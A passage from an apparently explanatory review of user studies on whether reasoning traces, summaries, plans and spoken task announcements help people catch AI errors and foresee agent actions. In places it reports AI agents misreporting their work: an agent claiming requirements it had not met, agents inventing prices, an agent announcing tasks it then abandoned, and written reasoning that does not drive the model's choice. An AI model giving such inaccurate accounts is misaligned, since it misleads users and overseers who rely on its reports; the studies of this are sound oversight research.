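For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the results were wrong.

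| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The rise in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48, and people caught no more errors with the new interface. The paper's averages imply that they found 13 of the 24 errors with each display. With the ordinary trace, they also wrongly rejected two correct results, compared with none with the new interface.

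People seemed to find errors faster, but the study had so few participants that the confidence interval includes no difference. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero. One possible cause of that rise is that the researchers wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own account of its work, so participants saw a green check mark beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting.

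### Reasoning traces and false trust

Language models can also show the reasoning they write before an answer. Companies often replace the full text with a summary. Two experiments in 2026 compared these formats with showing the answer alone.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They recruited 125 high school graduates to judge answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, most of which the participants could not easily solve. Each person saw one of five displays and judged eight answers, four of them wrong.

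| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw the full trace accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, and false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. People who saw the one-sided argument accepted more of both kinds of answer, but only 4 percentage points more of the wrong ones.

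Showing people arguments for and against an answer produced the least false trust. It also lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points compared with showing the answer alone. But the margin of error is about 14 points, and larger if the judgments weren't independent, so the idea deserves a larger test.

People's ratings of how helpful a full trace was were a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answers. When they rated a trace helpful, they had accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they had accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. They gave these ratings after making their judgments, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

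Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran the larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Too Much?*, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They gave 559 people ten reasoning problems of the kind used in law school admissions, along with help from an AI that got five of them right.

| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
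| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The summaries raised trust without improving results. This is the fairest comparison because both groups used the same model, GPT-5. The full traces came from a different model, and people had to press a button to see its final answer, so the lower score in that group may not be due to the trace alone.

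Fernandes and colleagues had expected both kinds of trace to improve performance. They had also expected summaries to help people judge how well they had done, but participants in all three groups overestimated their performance. On a 100-point scale, each group was only 5 to 7 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

The format of the reasoning may also affect how well people can check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people reasoning in six formats, some of it with a planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts. However, they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, and they wrongly flagged correct reasoning more often in the formats they preferred. Users may therefore prefer to see a plan even when another format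 is easier to check.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated raw traces from the reasoning model R1 as less predictable and more mentally demanding than summaries of those traces. The ratings show which text people found easier to follow, but not whether they could predict what the model would do next.

### An agent that announces its next task

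In a fast game, a player can see within seconds whether an agent does what it announced. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied 38 people who played Overcooked, a game about making soup in a shared kitchen, with an AI agent as their partner. In this hierarchical agent, one network chooses a task, such as fetching an onion, and another makes the moves to carry it out. A program announced the chosen task in text to 14 people and in speech to 10. The other 14 received no messages.

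People who received messages averaged 114 points per game, compared with 125 for those who did not. The message group's scores rose faster over the four games, by 9.3 points per game compared with 4.6. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect moderate effects.

Speech had one clear drawback, which was that people who heard the messages felt a weaker working bond with the agent. They rated it 3.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for those who read the messages and 4.7 for those who received none. Some people in the text group didn't notice the messages until the later games, which may be why text had no such effect.

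The agent chooses its task again at every time step, about ten times a second, but the program waits at least six seconds between messages, so the agent could reconsider its task about 60 times before the next announcement. The researchers think that speech nonetheless made the agent seem like a partner who would do what it said. One player noticed that it kept announcing one thing and doing another, and began watching its movements instead.

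The announcements were faithful because they came from the choice controlling the agent at that moment. They could still be poor forecasts, since the agent was not bound to finish a task it had announced. Measuring how often it finished those tasks would show how far a player could rely on the announcements.

Fernandes and Sardinha also describe an earlier system by Wang and colleagues that trains a separate network to predict an Overcooked agent's upcoming moves. The system shows these predictions to the human player, which can improve coordination. The player then doesn't have to infer the moves from the agent's current intention.

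### What the studies measured

None of these experiments asked people to predict a language-model agent's next steps and scored the predictions. A search found no newer studies that did. The trust question about plans comes closest to such a test.

| Study | Display | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Plan, then steps | Trust before and after execution, task results |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Traces and summaries | Error detection, speed, confidence |
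| Palod and colleagues | Traces, summaries and arguments | Error detection, false trust |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Traces and summaries | Task results, self-assessment, trust |
| Lim and colleagues | Six reasoning formats | Error detection, trust, preference |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | Announced tasks | Game scores, workload, opinions of the agent |

People who do well on one of these measures may still be poor at predicting what an agent will do. A user who has seen an agent invent prices it can't find might correctly predict that it will do so again, but miss the invented price in a long table. Another user might find the invented price by checking the aquarium's website, without having expected the agent to make one up. Task results are an even less direct measure of prediction, because people can do well by ignoring the agent and solving the problem themselves.

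Users' expectations of agents often seem to be wrong. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried typical tasks with the commercial agents Operator and Manus. They were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities did not match what they had imagined. Such a mismatch should lead to bad forecasts, though the size of the problem is unknown.

### Why long tasks are harder to predict

An agent's plan forecasts what it will do, but the agent may stop following it. Suppose an agent starts with a 20-step plan, and each step has a 5% chance of producing a surprise that makes it change course. The plan has a 36% chance of lasting to the end. If every step from the change onward counts as wrong, someone relying on the original plan would predict about 12 of the 20 steps correctly on average. If the agent showed its current plan every five steps, the average would rise to about 17.

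Frequent updates help only if people notice what has changed. Magentic-UI can revise its plan when it runs into an obstacle, and some participants wanted it to show more clearly how the new plan differed from the old one. Several participants also changed their minds during the task, adding items to a food order after seeing the menu. A forecast made at the start could not have accounted for these additions.

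An agent can also lose track of what has already happened. Chaduvula and colleagues used a language model to look for several kinds of mistakes in records of agents' runs. Inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Such errors make forecasting harder because a supervisor who knows the true state will expect the agent to act on it. For example, an agent that wrongly treats the outbound flight as booked will go straight to the return flight.

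A plan may remain on the screen after it has stopped influencing the agent. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) describes a way to test this. The researchers ask an agent to state its plan, record the rest of the run, and then replay the same actions and observations with the plan removed from the agent's history. If the two versions hardly differ at a given point, the plan probably no longer influences the agent much there. The test is imperfect because the agent's later messages stay in the replay and may repeat parts of the plan.

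The reasoning a model writes just before a move may have little influence on that move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), researchers had language models play four-in-a-row, cut parts of the search out of their written reasoning, and had them choose a move again. The results suggest that a model can write out a search without fully using it to decide. A supervisor who followed every branch could therefore expect a move that the model doesn't make.

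In the aquarium task, Magentic-UI consistently assumed early on that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents can get a different price. Every later calculation depended on that assumption, but only two of the 12 participants noticed it, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The plan would not have helped them foresee this, but experience with the agent might have. Visitors to the aquarium have to tick a box on its website to get the resident price. At a children's museum whose website lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. Someone who had seen both runs might guess that the agent tends to leave optional boxes unticked, and check for that first the next time it fills in a form.
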